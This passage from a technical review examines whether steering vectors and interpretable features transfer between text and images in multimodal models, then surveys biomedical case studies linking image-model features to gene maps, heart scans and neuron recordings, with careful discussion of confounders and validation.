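In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran this test on UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. These models generate an image by predicting one token after another, as they do with text, so researchers can add the same vector to either kind of token.

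To find a direction for happiness in text, the researchers used 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For pictures, they generated 100 scenes and had an image editor make the person in each look happy in one copy and sad in another. They represented a sentence by the model's activations at its last word, and a picture by the average activations over its tokens. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the happy and sad members of pair i, the steering vector at a given layer is

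v = (1/100) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

As in CounTEX, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, including their modality. The researchers scaled v to length one and added it to the tokens the model was generating:

h′ = h + α v̂.

A positive α should make the output happier and a negative α sadder. They steered four neighbouring layers at a time (eight in Emu3.5, which is about twice as deep) in the early, middle or late part of the model. In the transfer tests, they added the text vector to picture tokens, or the picture vector to text tokens, at the same layers and without adapting the vector.

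### How much of the effect carries over

For each of eight concepts, Zeng and colleagues generated outputs from 20 neutral prompts at a range of strengths. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without knowing which was which, and had to pick the one that showed more of, say, happiness. A tie counted as a failure. The researchers plotted the success rate against the strength and took the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if steering succeeded every time. They then divided the result for the transferred vector by the result for the native one:

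recovery on images = AUC(text vector on images) / AUC(image vector on images).

Recovery on text is the same ratio with the modalities swapped. In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text. The image average includes the left–right concept, which hardly transferred, but the text average excludes it because even the native text vector barely worked. Without left–right, recovery on images would be 95%.

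The next table gives the average over all three models and all three groups of layers.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad–happy) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age (young–old) | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness (clean–dirty) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos (peaceful–chaotic) | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size (small–large) | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth (far–near) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left–right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
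| Colour (blue–red) | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The two averages for emotion are equal, but the results vary by layer. In Liquid, the image vector had about half the native effect on text in the early and middle layers, but 1.35 times the native effect in the late ones. It is also unclear why the image vector for size works so poorly on text when the one for depth works well. The picture edits for depth also changed how much of the frame the object filled, so one might expect the two vectors to have similar effects.

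A ratio above 1 means that a borrowed vector works better than a native one, but this is partly because the native vectors are weak. In the middle layers, image vectors reached an average AUC on images of only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying these AUCs by the average ratio gives a rough estimate for the text vectors of 0.54 in Emu3.5 (1.23 × 0.44) and 0.70 in UniAR (0.84 × 0.83). The text vectors therefore probably steered images better in UniAR, even though its ratio is lower.

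The ratios also compare effects measured at different strengths. Zeng and colleagues increased the strength in each setting until outputs began to break down, and the limit for images was higher with text vectors than with image vectors. They used strengths of up to 15 for text vectors and 10 for image vectors in UniAR, and up to 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5.

To check the judge, three people rated each of 320 pairs of outputs. The judge's agreement with the majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is reasonably good, but small differences between the ratios are unreliable. The text vector for left–right disturbed the images at the same strengths as the other text vectors, but the judge rarely reported the concept in them, so it evidently doesn't report a concept in every altered image.

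### Separate regions, similar directions

These results may seem hard to square with the modality gap, which also exists inside these models. A simplified model with two numbers shows how both can be true. Let the first number depend on the modality and the second on the mood:

- happy sentence (0, 1) and sad sentence (0, −1)
- happy picture (20, 1) and sad picture (20, −1)

The happy picture is closer to the sad picture (a distance of 2) than to the happy sentence (a distance of 20). But the vector from sad to happy is (0, 2) for both pictures and sentences, so a vector found in one modality also moves sad to happy in the other.

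Zeng and colleagues found a similar arrangement in UniAR's middle layers. For most concepts, the average picture at one pole, such as happy, was at least ten times closer to the average picture at the opposite pole, such as sad, than to the average sentence at the same pole. For emotion, it was 53 times closer. The step from sad to happy in text had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the same step in pictures, whereas two random directions would rarely exceed 0.03.

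Similar directions helped transfer in some cases. For text vectors applied to images in UniAR, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.76. Across all three models and both directions of transfer it was only 0.38, and for text vectors applied to images in Emu3.5 and Liquid it was slightly negative.

In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image directions for size and depth were almost perpendicular, with cosines of −0.02 and 0.03, but the text vectors still recovered 73% and 85% of the native effect on images. The text vector for depth therefore produces close-ups while barely moving activations along the average difference between near and far pictures. Later layers presumably respond to more than one direction for the same property, so a successful transfer doesn't prove that the two modalities represent the property in the same way.

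### Formal language and formal clothes

Zeng and colleagues also tried vectors for concepts that belong mainly to one modality. They built one from sentences that differ only in register, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". It worked as intended on text. An email inviting a friend to dinner began with "Hey" when they steered towards colloquial language and "Dear" when they steered towards formal language.

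Adding the same vector to UniAR's picture tokens put people in suits, stacked laundry neatly, and turned ordinary shoes into dress shoes. Neither the sentence pairs nor the prompts for these pictures mentioned clothing. Steering in the colloquial direction made scenes warmer and more cluttered.

The model may have a general concept of formality that includes both grammar and clothes. Alternatively, the vector may represent formal language, which the model has learned tends to accompany suits. Learned association seems the more likely explanation for a vector that Zeng and colleagues made from English sentences and their French translations, because its effects reflect associations with France rather than properties of the French language. It gave houses mansard roofs, turned a parked car into a vintage one, and made people look more feminine.

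Reversing the experiment could help show whether the model has a general concept of formality or only an association between formal language and suits. One could compute a vector from pictures of the same people in suits and in sportswear, then add it while the model writes text. If the model stopped using contractions even when writing about something unrelated to clothes, that would support a general concept. If it only mentioned suits more often, the link would look more like an association.

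Vectors from pictures can also change meaning when applied to text. A vector for low image resolution made UniAR's descriptions shorter and vaguer. In one example, the model described a blurry view of the city and added that it wasn't sure what it was doing. Random vectors of the same size didn't shorten the text, so the effect is specific to the direction. But "uncertain" would describe that direction at least as well as "low resolution", so a name that fits a vector in one modality needs to be checked in the other.

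### Different components for the same task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found more separation between modalities in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three vision–language models the same five tasks in two forms. One task was to count the bananas in either a list of words or a picture.

For each form, they looked for the circuit, meaning the attention heads and neurons that contribute most to the model's answer. They ranked the components by estimated effect on the answer. They replaced the activations of all the lower-ranked ones with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and kept the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

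The text and image circuits shared few components. After correcting for chance, the overlap was close to zero where the models processed the list or picture, 12% where they processed the question, and 38% at the last token, where they produced the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits between the text and image tasks. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, did little harm. These parts do equivalent work even though they consist largely of different components. Swapping the components that process the list or picture did as much harm as using random components.

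Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in late layers, after the model has passed much of their information on to later tokens. Venhoff and colleagues found a similarly late match. To make the text-like versions available sooner, Nikankin and colleagues copied the late activations of the image tokens back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap to the text tasks. Doing the same with text tokens usually helped less, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

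The steering results are consistent with each modality having separate circuits. One neuron might detect a smile in a picture and another the word "happy" in a sentence, and both might write to the same direction. Steering along that direction would then work in both modalities, even though a comparison of components would show no overlap.

### Edited facts that don't reach the picture

According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* that text vectors steer images well but image vectors have little effect on text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images. They also derived both kinds of vector from text inputs and tested the effect on text with short answers to questions, which leave less room for a change of mood to show than a free description does.

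These differences may explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Wang and Li also report limited transfer into text in models that generate everything token by token. Zeng and colleagues found an average recovery on text of only 0.59 in the middle layers of Emu3.5 and 0.39 in those of Liquid. UniAR seems to be the exception. Image vectors transfer more easily there, perhaps because its picture tokens come from an image encoder trained to match language, while those of the other two models were trained to reproduce pixels.

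Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited models' weights instead of steering the models. For example, they edited a model so that it would complete a sentence about an apple's colour with "blue", then prompted it to draw an apple without mentioning the colour. They made 2,971 such edits in three models, with three editing methods, and used another model to check the pictures.

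The best result on images was 18.5%, for a model called BLIP3o-4B. The same edits succeeded in text 76.3% of the time. (The paper's summary contrasts the 18.5% with a success rate of about 92% in text, but that figure comes from a different model and covers only some of the edits.)

Part of this gap has little to do with modality. An edit counted as successful in text if the model completed the edited sentence correctly. When Gao and colleagues instead put the object in a realistic context, success in text fell by roughly 70%. Many edits had changed the model's answer to one sentence without changing what it would say about the object elsewhere. Some of the facts, such as who created something, are also hard to draw.

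The structure of the models also matters because, in all three, a language model reads the prompt and passes its output to a separate image generator, so an edit can affect the picture only through that output. Gao and colleagues found that the edits changed the generator's input very little. When they had the edited model write down what it knew about the object before drawing it, image accuracy with one of the editing methods rose from 9.7% to 28.3% for Ovis-U1, but only from 18.5% to 19.3% for BLIP3o-4B. Even then, Ovis-U1 stated the new fact in 54% of cases, about twice as often as it drew it.

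Steering is also easier than editing a fact. Zeng and colleagues added their vectors directly to the picture tokens, could choose the vectors' strength, and needed only a general change, such as a happier scene. An edit that makes apples blue has to carry over to the picture without further intervention and leave the color of everything else unchanged. The part of a model that generates images could respond well to a text direction and still not receive an edited fact. Making the same edits in UniAR would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

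### Changing what a model sees

Directions learned from text can also affect how a model interprets a picture. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only language models and added them to vision–language models built on those language models. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added a "red" feature, learned from text, to the image tokens. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

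Their main experiment used broader vectors, for counting and for spatial relations such as "left of". On a test of 150 questions about spatial relations, the smaller PaliGemma 2 improved most when the spatial vector was added to the text tokens alone, from 76.0% to 83.3%, or 11 more correct answers. Adding it to the image tokens alone gave 78.7%, or 4 more correct answers, and adding it to both gave 81.3%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the model handling the question better rather than representing the picture differently. The counting vector helped more when added to the image tokens than to the text tokens, though the gains were small. The demonstration with red is less useful, but it is clearer evidence that a concept can carry over from text to images.

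Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, question whether single directions are the right thing to look for. Their method, LENS, divides a model's activations into 8,192 neighbourhoods, each with a centre and a few local directions of variation. To steer, they move an activation x part of the way towards a centre μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ.

They scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, combining how well it expressed the concept with how fluent it was. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, moving image tokens towards the centres of mostly text neighbourhoods scored 1.244. Moving text tokens towards the centres of mostly image neighbourhoods scored 0.921, and moving image tokens towards image centres scored 1.307. These are medians over concepts, using the best strength for each.

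At this layer, none of LLaVA's neighbourhoods mixed the two modalities substantially, so a text centre is far from where image tokens normally lie. At the highest strength, α = 0.8, only a fifth of the original activation remains. The picture was also plain grey, so the model had little else to describe. The result may therefore show only that the model can use text-like activations wherever they appear, not that its image tokens normally represent the same concepts.

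Kachko and colleagues also tried a difference-of-means vector built from sentences. It scored only 0.094 for concepts from mostly image neighbourhoods when added to image tokens at the same layer. Several differences between the experiments might explain the apparent conflict with Zeng and colleagues. The LENS vectors contrasted sentences about a concept with neutral sentences rather than using opposites such as happy and sad, and the outputs were descriptions rather than pictures. Layer 8 may also be too early, since image tokens start to resemble text late in other models. The number of mixed neighbourhoods in LLaVA rose from 0 at layer 8 to 472 at layer 29, while in Qwen3-VL it was 464 at layer 9 and only 61 at layer 18. A vector that fails at one layer could therefore work at another, and the right layer evidently depends on the model.

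### Tracing a single answer

Most of these experiments test whether a direction can change outputs in general. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, published in February 2026 by Yang, Xiong and colleagues, starts from a particular answer and works backwards.

In Google's Gemma 3 4B, Yang and colleagues replaced one part of every layer with a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. If the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are held fixed for a given prompt, the effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Adding up these effects gives a graph from the picture to the answer, and people then group similar features by hand.

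For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", the graph led from features for planets in general to features that combine the word "Mars" with its appearance. These combined features appeared only from about layer 20 of the model's 34 layers. Pictures of planets also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the pictures contained neither. A space shuttle feature that is active on a picture of Mars therefore reflects something real in the model but describes the picture poorly.

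The researchers then suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, which they had found in a separate picture. The model's later features and its answer changed to Earth. This comes closer to explaining a prediction than steering a neutral prompt does, but it doesn't show whether the Mars features were necessary, because the researchers made both changes at once and the Earth features alone might have changed the answer. They also ran the experiments on the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original, and judged the results by inspection.

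### Removing the concept from a prediction

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's output, but not that the direction produced a particular output. Suppose a model labels the person in a photograph as happy. Adding the text vector for happiness to the model's activations for other pictures may reliably produce the same label, but the model may have based its label for this photograph on the balloons in the background, through activations unrelated to the vector.

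To find out, one would have to take the direction away. If h is the activation of an image token, v̂ the text direction scaled to length one, and h̄ the average activation on neutral pictures, the removal is

h′ = h − ((h − h̄) · v̂) v̂.

If the photograph's value along the direction is 5 and neutral pictures average 3, this replaces the 5 with 3. Steering with a large negative α is a different test, because it could push the value far below 3 and make the person look sad.

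One would apply the removal to every image token and at all later layers, since the model might otherwise rebuild what was lost. The important measurement is how much more this lowers the probability of the answer "happy" than removing random directions in the same way and by the same amount. Other answers, such as the colour of the person's jacket, should stay the same. Kravets and colleagues came close to this when they subtracted text features from image tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues used a similar kind of replacement to test their circuits. The steering experiments above didn't include this removal test for a transferred vector.

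A text direction that steers a model well may not work as well for removing a concept. With a cosine of 0.47 between the text and image directions, removing the text direction takes away only 0.47², or 22%, of the squared length of the average difference between happy and sad pictures. For size in UniAR, it would take away almost nothing, although the text vector steers the size of objects quite well. Steering can make up for a poor match by adding more of the vector, but removal can't take out more of a direction than is there. The model might still depend heavily on the small part that the two directions share, so the effect of removal is hard to predict without testing it.

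If removing the text direction doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the concept, or it may have another way to reach the same answer. Removing the direction found in pictures as well would help to distinguish these cases. If the answer then changes, the text direction can make the model output "happy", but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer for this photograph.

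## Case studies in pathology, cardiology and cell biology

When researchers use CLIP to name an image feature, the name depends on what CLIP associates with the picture. Scientists can often do better by measuring the same tissue, heart or cell in two ways. For example, if a feature learned only from images is active where an instrument detects the genes of plasma cells, the match can't come from an image–text model's word associations.

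### Matching image features to gene maps

In November 2026, Vilars and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark called BioScore, which measures how well an image model's features follow 52 cell types. They compared eight pathology models, trained on microscope images of stained tissue, with three models trained on ordinary photographs.

The tissue came from 13 organs and included healthy and cancerous samples. Vilars and colleagues divided the images of 27 sections into about 112,000 square patches, each 0.12 mm wide. For every patch, they had a count of each gene's RNA transcripts, measured on the same section.

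The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each image model on 1.29 million patches, without any gene data. The autoencoders had between 6,144 and 20,480 features. Having more features makes a chance match more likely, so they clustered each model's features into 3,000 groups.

The gene maps use published lists of marker genes. For each marker, the method divides the number of transcripts in a patch by the number expected from how common the gene is and how much RNA the patch contains. It then averages the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, so a score of 2 means about four times the expected amount. If two of three markers are at eight times their expected level and the third is at an eighth of it, the score is (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = 1, compared with 3 if all three were at eight times. Negative scores are set to zero. A pathologist checked the finished maps against the images.

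BioScore then searches for the group of features whose activity best follows each map. It scores each group by its correlation with the map minus a penalty for impurity, because a feature for immune cells in general would also correlate with plasma cells.

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.5 because the two often lie close together. If the feature followed plasma cells and nothing else, apart from noise, its correlation with B cells should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the extra 0.15 suggests that the feature also responds to B cells in their own right. BioScore gives the penalty a weight of 3, so with B cells as the only rival the score falls from 0.6 to

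0.6 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.15.

With several rivals, the penalty uses the root mean square of the excesses. For a feature g and a kind of cell s, with ρ for correlation, the score is

Q = ρ(g, s) − 3 · √( average over rivals s′ of max(0, ρ(g, s′) − ρ(s, s′) · ρ(g, s))² ).

If B cells were the only one of 51 rivals with an excess, the score would fall only to about 0.54. If 30 of the 51 had the same excess, it would fall to about 0.25. The penalty is therefore good at excluding features for immune cells in general, but a feature that fails to distinguish between just two kinds of cell can still score well.

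Without the penalty, many of the 52 kinds of cell shared a best match, so together they matched only 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the model. The penalty raised this to 46 to 51. It hardly changed the ranking of the models, so it matters most to someone who wants to name individual features.

### What the image models represent

Every pathology model scored higher (0.299 to 0.371) than every model trained on ordinary photographs (0.214 to 0.232). The next table shows the best and worst pathology models and two of the others. The columns for individual cell types give correlations with the gene map. Islet cells are the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas.

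| Model | BioScore | Islet cells, best group | Islet cells, probe | B cells, best group | B cells, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow (pathology) | 0.371 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| CHIEF (pathology) | 0.299 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DINOv3 (photographs) | 0.232 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| CLIP (photographs) | 0.214 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The probe is a regression that learns to predict each gene map from the model's full embedding, then makes predictions for a section it hasn't seen. Vilars and colleagues used it on the 27 cell types that are clearly present on at least two sections. The probe ranked the 11 models in nearly the same order as BioScore, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. But for individual cell types, the two methods often ranked the pathology models quite differently.

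The probe's average correlations were higher (0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best groups), so the embeddings contain information about cells that no single group captures. Islet cells are an exception, possibly because the probe had too few examples to learn from. BioScore also has an easier task, because it chooses each group on the same sections it uses for scoring.

The models trained on photographs are a useful control. For seven kinds of cell, including T cells and ovarian cancer cells, they followed the gene map about as well as the pathology models did. A match for one of these cell types is weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to pathology, since crowded or unusually dark tissue might be enough to produce it. A match for islet cells is much stronger evidence, because the average correlation was 0.57 for the pathology models and 0.09 for the photograph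 models. Neither kind of model had a group that followed mast cells or one type of natural killer cell. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect a whole patch's embedding much.

Immune cells account for 31 of the 52 kinds of cell because the instrument's gene panels include many immune genes. Fibroblasts and liver cells are missing because no panel included their main markers. BioScore averages within each class of cells first so that immune cells don't dominate.

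Another 25 cell types are clearly present on only one section. BioScore pools patches from several sections, so a feature that responded to something peculiar to that section, such as its staining, could also correlate with the gene map. Testing the match on a second section from another laboratory would help rule this out.

BioScore measures only correspondence, since a cancer classifier built on Virchow could ignore the islet features completely without changing Virchow's score.

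### Pathologists as interpreters

Gene counts don't cover everything a pathologist might want to know about. A fold in the tissue has no marker genes, for example, and the shape of a gland may not have any either. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (June 2026), Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (not the team behind CounTEX) had people name the features instead of relying on gene counts. Their method, PICASSO, uses a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 features, trained on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. The underlying image model is Virchow2, which BioScore also tested.

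Two pathologists looked at the patches that most strongly activated a feature and described what the patches had in common. Some features were too subtle for this, so an image generator redrew a patch several times, turning the feature up a little more each time. For one feature, the number of lymphocytes visibly increased. Pathologists can use this method to name things that gene counts don't measure, but it takes expert time. Their judgement is also less independent than a gene count, because they are looking at the same kind of image as the model.

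PICASSO also tests whether a classifier relies on particular features. For a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, Kim and colleagues ranked the features by their contribution to each prediction, using integrated gradients as TEXTER does. Switching off the top five features changed the prediction from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of 1,000 images.

The most important feature responded to sheets of large tumour cells. This is unsurprising for a tumour classifier, but it is reassuring because the classifier could have relied on an artefact. The second feature responded to a mixture of tumour cells and lymphocytes.

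Kim and colleagues then compared these features with gene activity in lymph nodes from four patients. The first feature had its highest correlation (0.49) with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial tissue, the tissue type breast cancer comes from. The second correlated with both a B-cell marker and genes linked to breast cancer, which fits the pathologists' description of a mixture.

The classifier relies on a feature that correlates with PIGR activity, but it may not rely on what the gene indicates. The correlation is 0.49, so the gene accounts for only about a quarter of the feature's variation, and the classifier may be using the rest. One could check this by comparing tumour patches with high and low PIGR activity. If switching off the feature affected predictions equally in both groups, the gene would add little to the explanation.

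In another test, the researchers planted a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on images in which folded tissue usually appeared with the label "normal". On test images in which folds appeared with tumours instead, the classifier found only 61% of the tumours, compared with 99% on images like those it was trained on. Switching off the five features for folds raised the 61% to 95% without retraining. This is good evidence that the features were named correctly, because the researchers knew in advance that folds were the shortcut.

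Kim and colleagues also increased ten lymphocyte features in images from 76 breast cancer patients to simulate a treatment that gives patients extra immune cells. A survival model then predicted lower risk. The result shows how the survival model responds to lymphocytes, but not whether the treatment would help, and the researchers say the simulation can't replace a clinical trial.

### From heart traces to heart scans

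An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity quickly and cheaply, while an MRI scan shows its structure but costs much more. *Cross-modal autoencoder framework learns holistic representations of cardiovascular state* (Radhakrishnan, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used data from 38,686 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, who had both tests on the same day.

The network has an encoder and a decoder for each modality. The encoders turn a trace or a scan into a code of 256 numbers, and the decoders turn a code back into a trace or a scan. Training matches each person's two codes, much as CLIP matches images and captions, and also penalises poor reconstruction. The trained network can then encode a trace and decode it as a scan.

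Using the trace alone, the system predicted measurements such as the mass of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, better than models without the paired training did. Its results for disease were modest, with an AUROC of 0.756 for an abnormally heavy left ventricle and 0.572, barely better than chance, for weak pumping. The definition of "heavy" accounted for body size and used different thresholds for men and women, so the first result isn't simply due to the model recognising large people.

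Doubling the number of unlabelled pairs raised the average R² by about 0.016, while doubling the number of labelled scans raised it by only 0.007.

These results include predictions but no explanations of them. To test whether another model relies on ventricular mass when it predicts heart failure from a trace, one could shift the trace's code towards higher mass, decode it as a new trace, and see whether the predicted risk changes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did the first part of this test. When they shifted codes from low to high mass, for example, the decoded scans showed heavier ventricles. They used this to check the shared code rather than to explain a classifier.

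A scan generated from a trace needs particular caution because it looks like a measurement. If two patients have the same trace but only one has a scar, they get the same generated scan. The decoder fills in whatever the trace doesn't determine, based on the scans it learned from.

MODES, a later system by some of the same researchers, separates the information that traces and scans share from the information that only one of them contains. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *New MODES of evaluating diagnostic data* reports that MODES gives a better picture of a person's health than earlier models. This separation could also help with explanations, because a property visible on a scan can explain a prediction from a trace only if the trace contains information about that property.

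#### Genetic associations

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also searched for genetic variants that affect the heart. A standard search limited to the fewer than 5,000 scans with measurements found no significant variants. When they used their system to predict the measurements for the whole group, they found dozens. Many were already known, including variants in BAG3 linked to the right ventricle's pumping.

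They then searched for variants without using any measurements, by testing whether people with different versions of a variant had different codes. They first removed every direction in the code from which a linear regression could predict confounders such as ancestry, age, sex or the centre where the person was examined. The search couldn't recover the genetic signals without this step. They again found known variants, such as those in NOS1AP and SCN10A. They also found some, including variants in NRP1 and USP34, that earlier studies had linked to cholesterol or heart disease but not to traces or scans.

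The known variants are good evidence that the codes capture real biology, but they don't show that the new variants affect the heart directly. The codes can predict body mass, and when the researchers searched for variants linked to predicted body mass, they found the well-known obesity gene FTO. They didn't list body mass among the confounders, so a variant could appear in the general search because it affects weight. They also removed confounders with linear regression, which can miss more complicated effects of age or sex.

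*Applying multimodal AI to physiological waveforms improves genetic prediction of cardiovascular traits* describes M-REGLE, a similar method that combines electrocardiograms with optical recordings of the pulse. Like the search by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, it looks for genes linked to a learned code and doesn't explain individual predictions.

#### Heart scans and gene activity

Heart scans are harder to match with gene activity than microscope images of tissue are, because a microscope image shows the same tissue in which gene activity is measured. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to address this problem. Researchers can take one tissue sample from an area that looks scarred on the scan and another from an area that doesn't, or use live MRI to guide a biopsy.

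Even then, scans can be matched to gene measurements only coarsely. Heart scans resolve millimetres at best, while a widely used gene-mapping method measures spots 0.1 mm apart, or about 100 spots per square millimetre of tissue. Cutting tissue also changes its shape. Studies typically have only tens to low hundreds of paired samples, and many heart failure patients also have diabetes, kidney disease or obesity, which could affect both the scan and the gene measurements.

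### Linking genes to electrical activity in neurons

In cell biology, researchers can measure both kinds of data in the same cell. In *Explainable multi-task learning for multi-modality biological data analysis*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used gene activity and electrical recordings from 3,395 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Their network, UnitedNet, alternates between learning to sort cells into types and learning to predict one kind of data from the other.

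To score the link between a gene and an electrical property, Tang and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Suppose the network's average prediction is 50 spikes per second. For one neuron, the prediction rises to 60 if the network is given only the activity of gene A, to 54 with only gene B, and to 70 with both. The value for each gene is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

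gene A: ((60 − 50) + (70 − 54)) / 2 = 13,
gene B: ((54 − 50) + (70 − 60)) / 2 = 7.

The two values add up to 20, the difference between this prediction and the average. Tang and colleagues first select the genes and electrical properties that matter most for recognising a type of neuron. They then calculate the Shapley value of each selected gene for each selected property and average the absolute values over the neurons of that type. Because they take absolute values, the resulting score doesn't show whether a gene raises or lowers the property.

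This explains the network's predictions about electrical activity in terms of genes, but it doesn't show that the gene affects the neuron. If two genes are always active together, the network can use either one, so the gene that gets the score may have no effect on the neuron.

For Pvalb neurons, the network linked the gene Lrrc38 to the average firing rate. Earlier studies had shown that a related protein regulates potassium channels important for firing, so the link is plausible but not entirely new. Seven genes and seven electrical properties would also give 49 possible links, and a researcher who searched the literature for each would probably find support for a few by chance. A stronger test would check whether earlier work supports the highest-scoring links more often than randomly chosen ones.

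Tang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single features. Shapley values identified known markers of a cell type with 72% accuracy, compared with 51% for randomly chosen features. The highest-ranked features also stayed much the same when the researchers retrained the network on different parts of the data. This stability can't rule out confounding, because a gene that merely correlates with the important one will do so in every part of the data.

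The team also applied UnitedNet to bone marrow cells, using data on gene activity and on which stretches of DNA were accessible. In CD8+ T cells, a type of immune cell, three DNA sites were strongly linked to important genes. Earlier work had connected two of them, PROS1 and KDM6B, with these cells. The third, KDM2B, was known to play a part in T-cell leukaemia, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it may also help regulate how CD8+ T cells form. They leave laboratory tests of the links to future work.

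### From a link to a discovery

A link such as the one for KDM2B is only a candidate discovery until researchers have ruled out known confounders, replicated it in new data and, ideally, confirmed it by experiment. Proposing such candidates is becoming easier to automate. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method that interprets slide classifiers to propose links between the appearance of tissue and clinical attributes.

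PICASSO provides a candidate biomarker for lung cancers with mutations in the gene EGFR. These mutations help doctors choose a treatment, and image models can predict them from ordinary stained slides. Kim and colleagues found that two features were especially important for this prediction. Both respond to "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the open space of a gland. Across 530 patients, the features' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33. The paper's abstract calls hobnailing a previously unrecognised biomarker, but the discussion says it needs validation in independent groups of patients.

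Confounders could produce correlations of this size. Suppose hospital A's scanner gives every slide a blue tint and 40 of its 50 patients have a mutation, while hospital B's slides have no tint and 10 of its 50 patients have the mutation. Across all 100 patients, the correlation between the tint and the mutation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

The tint is the same for everyone within a hospital, so it can't predict anything there, and repeating the analysis separately for each hospital would expose the problem. The mix of patients can mislead in the same way. EGFR mutations are more common in people who have never smoked, so a feature that tracks the effects of smoking on the lungs would also be linked to the mutations. Medication can reverse a link. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' data, people diagnosed with high cholesterol tended to have lower levels of LDL cholesterol, presumably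 because they were taking drugs for it.

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for scanner effects directly. They had two matched sets of images of 8,141 prostate cancer samples. The sets were made under different conditions, so a feature that differed between them reflected the preparation or the scan rather than the patient. The researchers ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how well each distinguished the two sets, removed the highest-ranked features, and trained a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

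The gains were small. Under the two familiar conditions, removing features gave an average AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.684 for the original embedding and 0.693 for the autoencoder with all its features. Under four new conditions, the average rose from 0.614 to 0.622 with 3,500 of the 3,840 features removed. For unusually thin tissue sections, AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Removing 3,500 random features would be a useful comparison, since a classifier with fewer inputs may generalise better anyway. Scanner effects evidently extend beyond a few features, so removing the obvious ones doesn't show that a link is free of these effects.

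Replication should use patients from other hospitals and, if possible, another scanner. A held-out part of the same collection isn't enough, because it usually has the same confounders. The last step is to change the supposed cause. For hobnailing, one could introduce an EGFR mutation into lung cells and see whether they take on the hobnail shape. For Lrrc38, one could reduce the gene's activity in Pvalb neurons and measure their firing.

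The table shows how far the main candidates have got.

| Link | Handling of confounders | Support from other data | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobnailing and EGFR mutations | Correlations without adjustment | Gene activity from two patients | Still needed |
| NRP1, USP34 and the heart | Adjusted for ancestry, centre, age and sex | Earlier links to cholesterol or heart disease | Still needed |
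| Lrrc38 and firing rate | Analysed within one type of neuron | Earlier studies of a related protein | Indirect, from earlier work |
| KDM2B and CD8+ T cells | Analysed within one type of cell, in 13 batches | A related gene has a similar role | Still needed |

BioScore isn't in the table because it compares models with known cell types. The same method could produce candidates, for instance if a feature tracked a set of genes that no one had linked to a visible pattern.

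### Do experts do better with these explanations?

These studies test models, features and links, but not whether experts make better decisions. Pathologists checked the gene maps for BioScore and named features for PICASSO, which shows that experts can recognise many of the features, but not that access to them would make diagnosis more accurate or faster.

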